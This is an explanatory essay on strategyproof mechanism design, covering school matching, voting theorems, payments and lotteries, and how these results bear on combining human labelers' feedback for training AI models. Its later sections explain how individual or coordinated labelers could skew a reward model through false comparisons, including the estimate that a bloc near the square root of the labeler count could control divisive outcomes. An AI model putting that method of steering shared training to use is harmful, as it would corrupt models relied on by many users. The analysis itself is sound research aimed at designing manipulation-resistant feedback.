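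Distrust is a weaker explanation, at least for these systems. Almost all the American students (97.3%) trusted the organisers to run the algorithm honestly. Far fewer trusted other applicants to rank truthfully, but that distrust had no detectable effect on their own lists. Only three of the Israeli applicants interviewed by telephone said they made their choice because they misunderstood or mistrusted the system. Organisers with a worse reputation might get a different result.

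Students who overestimated their performance were about eight percentage points more likely to rank honestly, other things being equal. Rees-Jones and Skowronek suggest that these students also overestimated their chances and so saw less need to rank strategically.

People may also misreport to protect themselves against rejection. Someone might put a safer program first to avoid the disappointment of missing their real first choice, and this would be rational if the disappointment mattered enough to them. Rees-Jones and Skowronek tested this by reminding half of their students which program they expected to get, just before the students submitted their lists. The reminder had no measurable effect, but a reminder about gift cards may not reproduce what people feel after months of hoping for a particular hospital.

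However, expecting to do badly causes people to misreport. Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by the economist Shengwu Li in which 72 people, in groups of four, ranked small cash prizes over ten rounds. A random score decided who picked first. People with the lowest score were about 37 percentage points more likely to misreport than people with the highest. Because the scores were random, differences in ability can't explain the gap.

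People with low scores may simply have had less reason to take care. Whoever picks last gets the one remaining prize, whatever list they submit. Georgy Artemov, Yeon-Koo Che and Yinghua He made a similar argument about Australian college admissions, where many applicants submitted lists that could only hurt them, but most of these mistakes did not affect the outcome. The Hungarian evidence also fits this explanation. Shorrer and Sóvágó report in a later draft of *Obvious Mistakes* that when a reform made waivers harder to win in some programs, the rate of mistakes in those programs quadrupled.

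Mistakes that make no difference to the student can't explain all false lists. In the gift-card experiment, every false list lowered expected earnings, yet 14% of students in the second-highest tenth of test scores submitted one, though students with high scores had the most to lose. A false list that doesn't change a student's seat can also mislead anyone who uses the lists as data. In the earlier example of deferred acceptance, student 3 wants school B most, then A, then C, and ends up at C. Student 3 could have listed only C and got the same seat, but anyone studying the lists would have concluded that C was the student's favourite.

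Fack, Grenet and He (2015), in *Beyond Truth-Telling*, met this problem in the records of 1,590 pupils who applied to 11 high schools in Paris. The data were consistent with each pupil getting the best school that would have admitted them, but not with honest lists. If the researchers assumed honest lists anyway, they seriously underestimated the demand for popular and small schools, which many pupils had presumably left out as hopeless. (The Paris system differs from standard deferred acceptance in ways that make it not fully strategyproof, so some of those pupils may have had good reason to be strategic.)

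A school district can often tolerate mistakes that don't leave a student with a worse seat, because its main job is to assign seats. A developer training a reward model uses the reports themselves to predict what people would prefer in cases nobody has rated, so a mistake would go into the training data even if it did the labeler no harm.

### Rules whose safety is easy to see

Perhaps some mechanisms make honesty easier to recognise as the best choice. Li proposed a stricter standard, obvious strategyproofness, which two auctions illustrate.

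Suppose a painting is worth $50 to you. In a sealed-bid second-price auction, everyone bids in secret and the highest bidder wins, but pays only the second-highest bid. Your best bid is $50. Bidding $60 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between $50 and $60, and then you pay more than the painting is worth to you. But to see this, you have to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid. If you look only at the range of outcomes each bid could bring, bidding $60 can look better, because a $50 bid might win nothing while a $60 bid might get you the painting for $10.

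In an ascending auction, the price rises on a clock and bidders drop out until one is left, who pays the price at which the last rival dropped out. Suppose the item is worth $50 to you. When the clock shows $40, dropping out leaves you with nothing, while staying until $50 can't leave you worse off than that and may win you the item at a profit. Once the price passes $50, staying can't earn you a profit and may lose you money. You can therefore see the right choice at every price without reasoning about what the others will do.

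Li's definition captures this difference. Take the moment when an honest plan and some other plan first call for different actions. Honesty is obviously best if its worst possible result is at least as good as the other plan's best possible result:

$$\min_{\theta_{-i}} u_i(\text{honest plan})\;\ge\;\max_{\theta_{-i}} u_i(\text{other plan})$$

Obvious strategyproofness requires that, from the point where a truthful plan and a deviation first differ, the worst outcome of the truthful plan be at least as good as the best outcome of the deviation, across everything the others might still do. Ordinary strategyproofness is less strict because it compares the two plans separately for each fixed set of the others' reports $\theta_{-i}$. Rees-Jones reports that Li found people behaved truthfully more often in laboratory versions of mechanisms that meet the stricter standard.

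Deferred acceptance is not obviously strategy-proof when students submit lists, because the worst result of honesty can be worse than the best result of lying. Student 3's honest list can end in C, the worst school, while a false list with A at the top can end in A if the other two students want other schools. Whenever the false list would get student 3 into A, the honest list would do at least as well, but student 3 can see this only by comparing the two while holding the other students' lists fixed.

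Asking students for their choices step by step doesn't always solve the problem. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski proved that no stable mechanism can be obviously strategyproof for applicants in every market. It can work, for example, when all schools rank students in the same order. Students can then take turns choosing from the seats that are left, and nobody has a reason to pick anything but their favourite. The prize experiment used the same rule but had people submit rankings beforehand, and 29% of the lists were false.

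Another approach is to keep deferred acceptance but describe it to students as a choice from a menu of schools determined by other people's lists. Yannai Gonczarowski, Ori Heffetz and colleagues compared this description with others in a laboratory experiment. Many participants learned to work out the algorithm's results step by step without necessarily understanding why honesty was safe. Describing strategyproofness in terms of a menu explained this significantly better than the alternatives. The average effect on people's rankings was small, but those who understood strategyproofness well ranked honestly at very high rates.

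### Language models as applicants

People may soon let AI systems fill in such lists, and language models are unlikely to make the same mistakes as people. Hoshino and colleagues tested two models from 2025, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in markets with five applicants and five places. A separate copy of the model acted for each applicant. Each copy received its applicant's preferences, everyone else's preferences and a description of the rule, and then submitted a ranking. They ran each combination of model, rule, preferences and setting 100 times. For deferred acceptance and its efficiency-adjusted version, they reused the instructions from the earlier experiment with people.

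| Mechanism | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | about 55% honest | 95% honest |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | about 70% honest | 87% honest |

The figures are for the two sets of preferences under which a participant could gain by submitting a false list in the efficiency-adjusted version. The models reported truthfully more often than people did under both rules. They were also more truthful under the strategyproof rule than under the other, which people were not. Under the Boston mechanism, the models often misreported their preferences and often gained by doing so.

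But a proof of strategyproofness didn't reliably predict the models' behaviour either. Under top trading cycles, which is strategyproof, Gemini's rate of honest lists was mostly between 70% and 90%, lower than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, which is not. Averaged over all the rules, the models also submitted slightly fewer honest lists when the instructions described job seekers and companies (58%) than when the instructions described schools or nurseries (62%).

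When the models misreported under the efficiency-adjusted rule, they often ended up worse off. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether the models had failed to follow a complicated procedure or had followed it and then reasoned badly about tactics. The high rates of honesty are also hard to interpret, because the models sometimes named the mechanism and its best strategy without any hint in the instructions and so may have been recalling the textbook answer. If so, they could do much worse with a new rule, such as one designed for combining feedback on AI. The experiment also gave each model its preferences, so it didn't test how well a model would represent what its user wants.

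### Testing a feedback scheme

If a developer adopted a strategyproof rule for combining labelers' ratings, the labelers would have no reason to lie. Some would probably lie anyway, and the developer would not know which ones. Asking them would probably not identify all of them. When researchers telephoned Israeli applicants who had passed up funding on their lists, only 29 of 53 acknowledged it.

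The studies suggest better checks. A developer could run a paid practice round, much like the gift-card experiment, in which it assigns labelers their preferences and counts the false reports. It could also include comparisons where nearly everyone should prefer the same response, just as nearly everyone should prefer a funded place. This second check would catch careless labelers as well as strategic ones, so the developer would need to tell them apart by asking what they thought a false rating would achieve. Neither check reveals whether someone has answered honestly on a contested moral question, where nobody else knows their true answer.

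Rees-Jones describes an experiment by Pablo Guillen and Rustamdjan Hakimov with top trading cycles, in which simply advising people to report truthfully worked much better than explaining the mechanism in detail. The same may be true for labelers, but they have to trust the developer, and the advice has to be true. Under a rule that averages ratings, a labeler can gain by exaggerating, so a developer who told labelers that honesty was always in their interest would be misleading them.

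## Why truthful reporting is easier to secure for individual places than for one shared model

School districts and the residency match can use deferred acceptance, which is strategyproof. When one decision applies to everyone, a theorem from the 1970s eliminates almost every candidate for a strategyproof rule.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, confirmed a conjecture that no significant voting system without an element of chance can prevent strategic voting. The economist Mark Satterthwaite proved the same result independently. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, states it precisely. Suppose that people may rank the options in any order, and that a rule picks a single winner from their rankings without using chance. Then at least one of these things is true:

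- Someone can sometimes get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.
- One person is a dictator, who always gets their favourite among the options that can win.
- At most two options can ever win.

The theorem holds for any number of voters, and whether or not they may rank options as equal.

Suppose five people are deciding what a chatbot should do when a user asks which of two candidates to vote for. It could decline to answer, summarise the case for each candidate, or recommend one.

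| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Bill | Decline | Summarise | Recommend |
| Carla | Summarise | Decline | Recommend |
| Dev and Ed | Recommend | Summarise | Decline |

They use a runoff, in which the option with the fewest first places drops out and its votes pass to each supporter's next choice. If everyone is honest, "summarise" drops out, Carla's vote passes to "decline", and "decline", Dev's last choice, wins by three votes to two. If Dev instead puts his second choice, "summarise", first, "recommend" drops out with one vote. Ed's vote then passes to "summarise", which beats "decline" by three to two. Dev therefore gets a result he prefers by misreporting his first choice.

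Another voting rule might remove this opportunity, but the theorem implies that it would create one elsewhere. The menu description of strategyproofness helps explain why. Suppose two people, Gita and Hal, are voting on three options, x, y and z, any of which can win. Under a strategyproof rule, Gita's ranking determines a menu, and Hal gets his favourite from it.

Suppose Gita likes x best, and this leaves Hal a menu of x and y, without z. If Hal likes z best and y second, y wins. But Gita may like z better than y. She could then claim that z was her favourite, and since Hal wants z too, the rule would have to choose it. Gita would have gained by lying. Hal's menu therefore can't leave out only some of the options. Either it contains nothing but Gita's favourite, which makes her the dictator, or it contains everything, which makes Hal the dictator. (The full proof takes a few more steps.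 It has to show, for example, that Hal's menu depends only on Gita's first choice.)

### Why school places are different

The proof relies on Gita caring which of two options wins when Hal's choice decides between them. The standard model of school assignment rules out most preferences of this kind. *Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2017) states the usual assumption that each person's welfare depends only on their own preferences and on what they receive.

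Assuming that a student cares only about her own seat severely restricts the preferences she can have. If three schools have one seat each, three students can fill them in six ways, and there are 720 strict rankings of those six assignments. A student who cares only about her own seat can have just six preferences, one for each order of the three schools. She is indifferent between any two assignments that give her the same seat, so she has no reason to misreport her preferences to influence which of them is chosen.

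Without this assumption, deferred acceptance is no longer strategyproof. In the earlier example with Rosa, Sam and Tara, Tara applies to P, is too low in its order to stay there, and ends up at R. Her application sets off a series of rejections that leaves both Rosa and Sam without their first choices. If Tara listed R first, she would still get R, and Rosa and Sam would get their first choices. Tara gains nothing from the false list if she cares only about her own seat, but she has a reason to submit it if Rosa is her friend and she wants Rosa to do well.

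When everyone shares a single AI model, labelers cannot be indifferent to what others receive. Azevedo and Budish treat voting as an allocation problem in which everyone must receive the same thing. Likewise, when one labeler's answers change the model, they change it for everyone, so each labeler has a stake in every effect of the others' answers.

The problem remains even when labelers only compare two responses at a time. The theorem allows a majority vote between two options, but this would help only if each comparison settled nothing more than which response the model gave to one prompt. Developers use comparisons to shape the model's behaviour on many other prompts, so a labeler who cares about those has far more than two possible results to consider.

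The theorem holds only under certain conditions, so a developer may be able to avoid it by changing them. The developer could collect opinions only on questions where people's preferences follow a simple pattern, or add chance or payments to the rule. It could also accept a rule that people can manipulate in principle and hope that, in a large enough group, nobody has much reason to manipulate it.

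### When opinions lie on one line

Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it in either direction. The five people's preferences about the chatbot are single-peaked, with "decline" at one end of the line, "summarise" in the middle and "recommend" at the other end.

A strategyproof rule for such preferences is to ask people for their favourites and choose the median. The favourites here, in order, are decline, decline, summarise, recommend and recommend, so the chatbot summarises. Dev would like to move the result towards "recommend", but his answer is already on that side of the median. Any other answer would leave the result unchanged or move it further from his favourite.

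The same reasoning explains why the median was safe from misreporting in the earlier example from Conitzer and colleagues. The honest ratings were 3, 6 and 6, and the first person could lower the average by reporting 0 but could not change the median.

Averaging can also spoil the data when everyone exaggerates. Once the first person reports 0, the other two can raise the average to 6 by reporting 9 each, and then nobody can get a result they prefer by changing only their own rating. The final score equals the median of their real opinions, which were 3, 6 and 6. But the developer has ratings of 0, 9 and 9, and would conclude that they disagree much more than they do.

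The median no longer protects against misreporting if even one person's preferences don't fit the line. Suppose Ed's first choice is "recommend", his second is "decline", and his last is "summarise", because he thinks an even-handed summary is the worst response. If he is honest, the median is "summarise". But if he claims that "decline" is his favourite, three of the five reported favourites are "decline", so the median becomes "decline", which he prefers to "summarise".

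Ratings raise a further difficulty, because taking their median removes the incentive to misreport only if each rater wants a response's final score to be close to the rating they think it deserves. But RLHF depends on how a response's score compares with those of other responses. Suppose a rater thinks response Y deserves a 7 and response Z a 6. The other two raters give Y a 5 and a 9, and both give Z an 8. With honest ratings, the medians are 7 for Y and 8 for Z, so training favours Z. If the rater gives Y a 10 instead, its median rises to 9 and training favours Y, the response the rater thinks is better.

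Most questions about a model's behaviour also involve more than one dimension. A developer could take a separate median on each, but this removes the incentive to lie only if what people want on one dimension doesn't depend on the result on another. Suppose three people choose, on scales from 0 to 10, how much medical detail a chatbot gives and how strongly it warns users. Lena's ideal is 8 for both, but if the warnings are weak, she wants the detail kept down to 3. The other two choose 3 and 6 for detail, and 1 and 2 for warnings. If Lena answers honestly, the warnings will be set at 2 and the detail at 6. By reporting 3 for detail instead of 8, she can lower the median to 3, the level she wants when warnings are weak.

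The economists Kim Border and James Jordan showed that even slight links of this kind can again make dictatorship the only strategyproof rule that respects unanimous wishes. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* suggests that such links are common in AI feedback, since a very helpful response may necessarily carry some risk of harm. Medians therefore work better for narrow questions, such as how long a typical answer should be, than for a model's behaviour as a whole.

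### Choosing by lottery

A different kind of truthful rule uses chance. Under random dictatorship, everyone submits a ballot, and the first choice on one randomly drawn ballot wins. Lying can't help you, because your ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then you get whatever you listed first.

Gibbard describes another truthful lottery, which draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. He proved that every strategyproof rule that uses rankings and chance is a mixture of rules that each either depend on only one person's ranking or limit the result to a fixed pair of options. If there are at least three options and the rule must never pick one that everyone ranks below another, it must be random dictatorship, though some people's ballots may be more likely to be drawn than others'. Gibbard considered all these mixtures "grossly defective" as ways for a community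 to make decisions.

Suppose ten people each have a different favourite, worth 1 to that person and 0 to everyone else, and a compromise is worth 0.9 to all of them. Random dictatorship never chooses the compromise, because nobody puts it first. Each person has a one in ten chance of getting their favourite, so the lottery is worth 0.1 to each, a ninth of what the compromise would give them. All ten would prefer the compromise, but the only truthful rule that always respects such a unanimous preference is one that makes one person a permanent dictator.

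Drawing two of the eleven options and voting between them does somewhat better. The compromise is drawn two times in eleven and then wins nine votes to one. The average value is about 0.25. But this rule can also select something terrible, if both options drawn are terrible.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can do arbitrarily badly compared with the choice that maximises total welfare. The worst cases arise when a few people feel very strongly about something and the large majority weakly prefers the opposite. Such extreme conflicts did not occur in the real judgements they tested, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses, so random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare. However, this calculation assumes that a fixed list of features captures what people care about.

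A developer would also have to decide how often to hold the draw. A single draw would give one person control of the whole model. If the model in effect drew a new labeler for every response, its answers would vary, which Conitzer and colleagues think might be fair on controversial questions. That variation would be dangerous when some answers could cause harm. Suppose one labeler in a hundred would let the model explain how to make a weapon. A user who asked a hundred times would have about a 63% chance of getting the explanation at least once.

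### Making people pay for their influence

Payments can also make it safe for people to report truthfully. Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, people report how much each option is worth to them, the option with the highest total is chosen, and each person pays an amount equal to the loss their participation causes the others. The example below has three people and three settings for a model.

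| Value in dollars | Strict | Moderate | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Jon | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Kay | 0 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 85 | 70 |

The moderate setting wins. Without Iris, the permissive setting would have won, because it is worth $70 to Jon and Kay together and the moderate one is worth $55. Iris therefore pays the $15 difference. Jon and Kay pay nothing, because the moderate setting would still have won if either of them had been absent.

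If Iris exaggerates to get the strict setting, she has to pay the $70 it costs the others, for a result worth $50 to her. If she claims not to care, she pays nothing but gets the permissive setting, which is worth nothing to her. Reporting honestly leaves her $15 ahead, which is better than either lie.

The fees do not stop people from coordinating false reports. Suppose Jon and Kay each claim that the permissive setting is worth $1,000 to them. It wins, and neither pays anything, because it would have won on the other's claim alone. One person with two accounts could do the same. *Aggregation* lists collusion and fake identities among the mechanism's weaknesses, and both are easy to arrange online.

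The precedents don't show how such payments would work. As the lecture notes *Mechanism design without money* point out, payments are illegal, unethical or impractical for organ donation and public schools, which is one reason designers in these fields use other methods. Paying for influence over a widely used AI model would raise a similar objection, because richer people can report a higher dollar value for the same strength of feeling and would therefore have more say.

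### Whether large numbers help

One vote among thousands rarely changes the result, so a large group might make lying pointless under almost any rule. Azevedo and Budish turn this intuition into a standard they call strategyproofness in the large. Let $\phi^n(\theta_i,m)$ be what person $i$ can expect to receive among $n$ participants after reporting $\theta_i$, if everyone else's report is an independent draw from a distribution $m$. A mechanism meets the standard if, for every gain $\varepsilon>0$, however small, and every $m$ that gives each possible report some chance,

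$$u_i\big(\phi^n(\theta_i,m)\big)\;\ge\;u_i\big(\phi^n(\theta_i',m)\big)-\varepsilon$$

once $n$ is large enough. You may still be able to gain by lying in some unlikely situation, but you can't expect to gain more than a trivial amount if you know only roughly what others will report.

The Boston mechanism fails this standard, because even in a huge city a family that knows which schools are popular can do better by ranking strategically. Deferred acceptance meets it, even for hospitals and other participants that receive applications, who could sometimes gain by lying in a small market. The Wharton School adopted a course allocation system that meets the standard but is not fully strategyproof. In its training manual, the school told students not to strategise, because each was one of 1,600 and couldn't influence course prices.

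Every voting rule that treats people alike also passes this test, because one person's vote has almost no effect in a large group. But that makes the result nearly worthless, since a voter gains almost nothing from answering honestly either. In a school match, a student in a large city has almost no effect on how competitive each school is, yet her list still determines which seat she gets. In a vote where 10,000 other people are each equally likely to choose either of two options, the chance that your vote breaks a tie is about 0.8%, and it is far smaller if they lean one way.

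Azevedo and Budish therefore add a stricter test that requires honesty to be clearly better than at least one other report in at least some circumstances. Standard market designs that pass the basic test also pass this one, but voting rules fail it. The difference matters to a developer because a labeler with no influence has no selfish reason to lie, but also no selfish reason to read the responses carefully, so pay and quality checks would have to provide one.

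Having many participants also gives little protection against people who act together. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) shows that the critical size for a group coordinating its votes is around $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of voters. Much smaller groups almost never change the result, much larger ones can almost always elect whomever they like, and between the two a group's power grows smoothly with its size. In simulations from *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010), a group of about $\sqrt{n}$ voters could make a randomly chosen candidate win about half the time.

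The threshold is so low because independent votes largely cancel out. If 10,000 people choose between two options at random, the winner's lead is typically around 100 votes. A bloc of 300 people, or 3% of voters, who all vote the same way will get the result they want about 99.9% of the time. The share needed to control the result shrinks as the group grows, so in a group of a million, 3,000 people, or 0.3%, would have the same power.

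These results assume that people vote independently and that every option has a real chance of winning. If almost everyone opposes an option, a group needs a fixed share of the electorate to push it through, so a few hundred activists couldn't easily get a model trained to help with bomb-making. They would have more success on divisive questions, where developers most need a fair way to combine opinions. The data set of language model responses that Wojtowicz and colleagues used had 2,387 annotators, the square root of which is about 49. A training process is more complicated than one vote, but the figure gives a rough idea of how few people might be enough.

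Group misreporting is also easier to prevent when people receive individual places than when they share one model. *Group Strategy-Proofness in private good economies* shows that, under suitable limits on preferences, many well-known rules for matching, house allocation and auctions prevent both individuals and groups from gaining by false reports. It attributes this to a structure the rules share.

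Two other defences are weaker still. Some researchers hoped that people would fail to manipulate a vote if working out which lie would help them required a very hard calculation. But Mossel and colleagues note that the hardness results concern the worst cases, and their own results suggest that typical cases are easy. Keeping people ignorant of the rule or of others' opinions may also reduce manipulation, but Conitzer and colleagues compare relying on such ignorance to relying on obscurity for computer security.

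### A model for each person

Personalisation could make a model's behaviour something each person receives separately, like a school place. A developer might train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each user and attach it to a shared base model. If your feedback affects only your own adapter, you have no reason to misreport what you want from it.

Many features of a model can be personalised, including the length of its answers, its tone, its humour and how much it explains. But personalisation removes the need for a mechanism, so the precedents have little to contribute here. School districts need deferred acceptance because a seat given to one child is unavailable to another, whereas giving one user short answers takes nothing from anyone else.

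The reply fails when people have "nosy" preferences about what other people's models do, such as wanting them not to reveal personal data or deceive their users. These people still have no reason to lie about what they want from their own model, but the system ignores their preferences about other people's models, which may be their strongest.

The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that leaving personal choices to individuals can produce a result that everyone likes less than an alternative. His example involves a prude, a libertine and a controversial book. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides about his own reading, the prude refuses and the libertine reads the book, although both would have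 preferred the prude to read it. Two users with personal models could end up in the same position if each were choosing whether to have a chatbot that would write such a book.

Some uses of AI can't be personalised. A hospital that uses a model to decide which patients to treat first can't give each patient a version that puts them first. Even where users have their own models, developers may want common limits on matters such as weapons or privacy. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies to the choice of those limits, and to any decision about which settings users can change, because both affect everybody.

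Even adapters may not keep people's feedback separate. Few users will rate enough responses to train a model on their ratings alone, so a developer has an incentive to also use feedback from similar people. Conitzer and colleagues outline a system that predicts a person's ratings from their characteristics and other people's feedback. Under such a system, a user's ratings also affect similar people's models, which again gives anyone who cares how those models behave a reason to misreport.

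## Truthful rules proposed for training on human feedback

Computer scientists have begun to design rules meant to keep labelers honest when their answers train one shared model. Because the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out a general solution, some proposals limit the preferences and models they consider, some charge people for influence, and others rely on checking answers against facts.

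### How a false comparison can pay

Standard reward learning behaves like the Borda count when labelers disagree. For a prompt $x$, let $P_x(y\succ y')$ be the share of labelers who prefer response $y$ to response $y'$, and let $D_x$ be the distribution from which the developer draws responses to compare. The Borda score of $y$ is its average share of wins:

$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D_x}\big[P_x(y\succ y')\big]$$

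Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that the reward model ranks responses by their share of wins if it has unlimited comparisons and can score each response separately. Training adjusts the scores until each response's average predicted share of wins equals its actual share. Because all the responses face the same opponents, a response with a higher predicted share always has a higher score.

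Suppose three labelers compare every pair of four responses.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelers 1 and 2 | W | X | Y | Z |
| Labeler 3, honest | X | W | Y | Z |
| Labeler 3, strategic | X | Y | Z | W |

If everyone is honest, W wins eight of its nine comparisons and X wins seven, so W scores highest. If labeler 3 claims that Y and Z are both better than W, W wins only six and X scores highest. The lie works because Borda favours responses that do reasonably well against everything, and labeler 3 has made W look more controversial than it is. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell with pointing out that RLHF can reward misreporting because of its link to Borda.

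According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems reduce each comparison to a single label by majority vote before training, instead of using the raw shares. The reward model then ranks responses by how many of these majority votes they win, which is Copeland's rule, another old voting rule. Labeler 3's lie would fail under this rule, since W would still beat each of the others by two votes to one. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to Copeland's rule too, so other lies would sometimes succeed.

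### What one labeler can do

Kleine Buening and colleagues model the problem with $k$ labelers who each compare $n$ pairs of responses. A known function $\phi(x,y)$ describes each response by a list of features, such as its length or how strongly it warns the user. Labeler $i$ has a weight for each feature and values the response at the weighted sum $\theta_i^{\top}\phi(x,y)$. An honest labeler chooses between responses with the Bradley–Terry probabilities these values imply, while a strategic one answers as if they had different weights. Labelers care about how the finished model behaves, and the developer wants to maximise their average welfare.

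Some recent methods estimate each labeler's weights separately and then add them up. This approach can fail badly. In an example adapted from the paper, ten labelers care only about accuracy, an eleventh cares only about mentions of a favourite product, and nobody cares about bullet points.

| | Accuracy | Product mentions | Bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Response B | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |

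If each labeler has a weight of 1 on the feature they care about, A is worth 9.9 in total and B is worth 0.01. If the method allows weights of up to 10, the eleventh labeler can get B chosen by answering as if only bullet points mattered, with a weight of 10. B then appears to be worth 10 and beats A. Exaggerating their interest in the product wouldn't work, because B barely mentions it. The eleventh labeler gains 0.01 by misreporting, and the developer ends up with a model that is almost worthless to everyone.

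The paper proves that, in the worst case, a single strategic labeler can eliminate nearly all the welfare this method could produce. It also shows that labelers can gain by lying under MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to serve the worst-off labeler as well as possible. The proof of near-total loss doesn't apply to the ordinary practice of pooling everyone's comparisons. There, a labeler who provides an eleventh of the answers to a question can change the share of votes by at most an eleventh.

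### The price of ruling out lies

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any fully strategyproof method can end up with only $1/k$ of the best possible welfare, where $k$ is the number of labelers. With 100 labelers, that is 1%. More data would not help, because the bound holds even if the developer knows every labeler's reported weights exactly.

The proof turns a training problem into an election in which each response is a candidate. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method that doesn't use chance must follow one labeler or choose from a fixed pair of responses. Suppose it follows labeler 1, whose favourite is worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, while another response is worth almost 1 to all $k$ labelers. The total value to the labelers is then about 1, when it could have been nearly $k$. Choosing from a fixed pair can also do badly, since both responses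 might be worthless to everyone.

The bound also applies to lotteries. A truthful lottery can miss a compromise that suits everyone, as in the earlier example of ten people with different favourites. The compromise is even harder to find when there are many possible responses.

This is a worst case, and real labelers may agree far more. But to do better in general, the developer has to either make assumptions about what labelers want or what the model can do, or accept a rule under which labelers can occasionally gain a little by lying.

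### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues do both. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, builds on the median rule, which is truthful when opinions can be placed along a single line. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a labeler's answers most likely. The algorithm has five steps.

1. Estimate each labeler's weights from that labeler's comparisons.
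2. Around each estimate, mark out the set of weights that are also plausible given the limited data.
3. Take every combination of plausible weights, one set per labeler, and calculate the median for each feature separately. This gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each model the developer could train by the possible median that makes it look worst.
5. Choose the model with the best worst-case score.

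Suppose three labelers' weights on technical detail are 2, 1 and −4, and the developer knows them exactly. The median is 1, so the algorithm makes the model as detailed as possible. The third labeler can't prevent this by reporting −100. The first two can't gain by exaggerating either, because they already have what they want.

This reasoning works only if the developer can set each feature without affecting the others. In the paper's terms, the average feature values that the available models can reach must form a box. The algorithm sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if it is negative. A labeler can influence only the sign of each median, and an honest report moves each sign toward the one the labeler prefers.

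With limited data, the guarantee is only approximate. An estimate might have the wrong sign by accident, so a labeler can sometimes gain by overstating a weight to make sure that the algorithm reads its sign correctly. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gain from any lie is at most

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $C$ is an unspecified constant. The number $\kappa_i$ is large when labeler $i$'s comparisons reveal little about some of the ways the model could end up behaving. Labelers can't influence it, because it depends on which pairs they see rather than how they answer. Four times as many comparisons from each labeler would halve the bound.

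Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a labeler who exaggerates a weight without changing its sign can't worsen the paper's bound on lost welfare. The exaggeration may even help by making the sign clearer.

### How much the guarantee covers

The bound on lost welfare has two parts:

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}}\;+\;C\,k\,\kappa^{*}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $\kappa^{*}$ measures how well the comparisons cover the behaviour of the best model. The first part shrinks with more labelers, but the second grows. If the number of labelers doubles, each must make about four times as many comparisons to keep the second part from growing, or about eight times as many in total.

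The data set of language model responses mentioned in the previous section has 2,387 annotators, with about 57 comparisons each, described by 15 features. For that data, $k\sqrt{d/n}$ alone is more than 1,200. The algorithm might do much better than its bound, but a developer can learn almost nothing from a bound that large.

The first part of the bound has a more basic problem, because it relies on the median weight approaching the average as the number of labelers grows. The paper states this for a wide class of distributions, but it is true only when the population's median and average are the same, as when opinions are spread evenly on both sides of the average. Suppose 60% of labelers have a weight of 1 on some feature and 40% have a weight of −3. The median is 1 and the average is −0.6, however many labelers there are. The algorithm would increase the feature even though decreasing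 it would produce more welfare. Exaggerating doesn't move the median because the median ignores how strongly people feel, so it also ignores strong feelings that are sincere.

The box is also a strong assumption. It fails if, for example, a more detailed answer has to be longer. Someone also has to choose the features in advance, but developers use human comparisons partly because nobody can list everything that makes a response good. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend their proofs from single responses to sequences of actions, but they don't test the algorithm on data.

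### Voting on each question

Wojtowicz and colleagues leave aside the problem of estimating preferences and ask what a developer should do with them once they are known. They also assume that people weigh a known list of features. A question $z$ in their framework is a prompt with two possible responses, and $\alpha_z$ is the difference between the responses' features. A model with parameters $\theta$ chooses the first response with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z^{\top}\theta)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve of the Bradley–Terry model. Its impact is

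$$\psi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\alpha_z\Big(\sigma(\alpha_z^{\top}\theta)-\tfrac12\Big)\Big]$$

averaged over the questions the model will meet in use. A model that chose at random would have an impact of zero.

The impacts that models can achieve form a convex shape, called the impact space, so a mixture of two achievable impacts is also achievable. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that every impact inside this shape corresponds to exactly one set of model parameters, ignoring differences that don't affect any question. A developer can therefore choose an impact first and then find a model that achieves it.

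The menu description of strategyproofness also applies to human feedback, where the items on each person's menu are impacts. Nobody has found a complete list of the mechanisms that fit this description, so the paper studies a family in which people in effect vote on each question.

Person $n$'s vote on question $z$ is $s_{z,n}=1$ if their reported weights favour the first response, and −1 if they favour the second. A function $f_z$ combines the votes into a number between −1 and 1, which must never fall when someone switches to the first response. If everyone agrees, it must follow them. The resulting impact is

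$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[f_z(s_{z,1},\dots,s_{z,N})\,\alpha_z\big]$$

Exaggerating a preference achieves nothing here, because only its direction counts. Welfare also adds up across questions, so nobody can gain by giving up one vote to win another. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because each vote is between two options. But the paper's guarantee covers only models that choose between two options, and a chatbot writing an answer has countless options.

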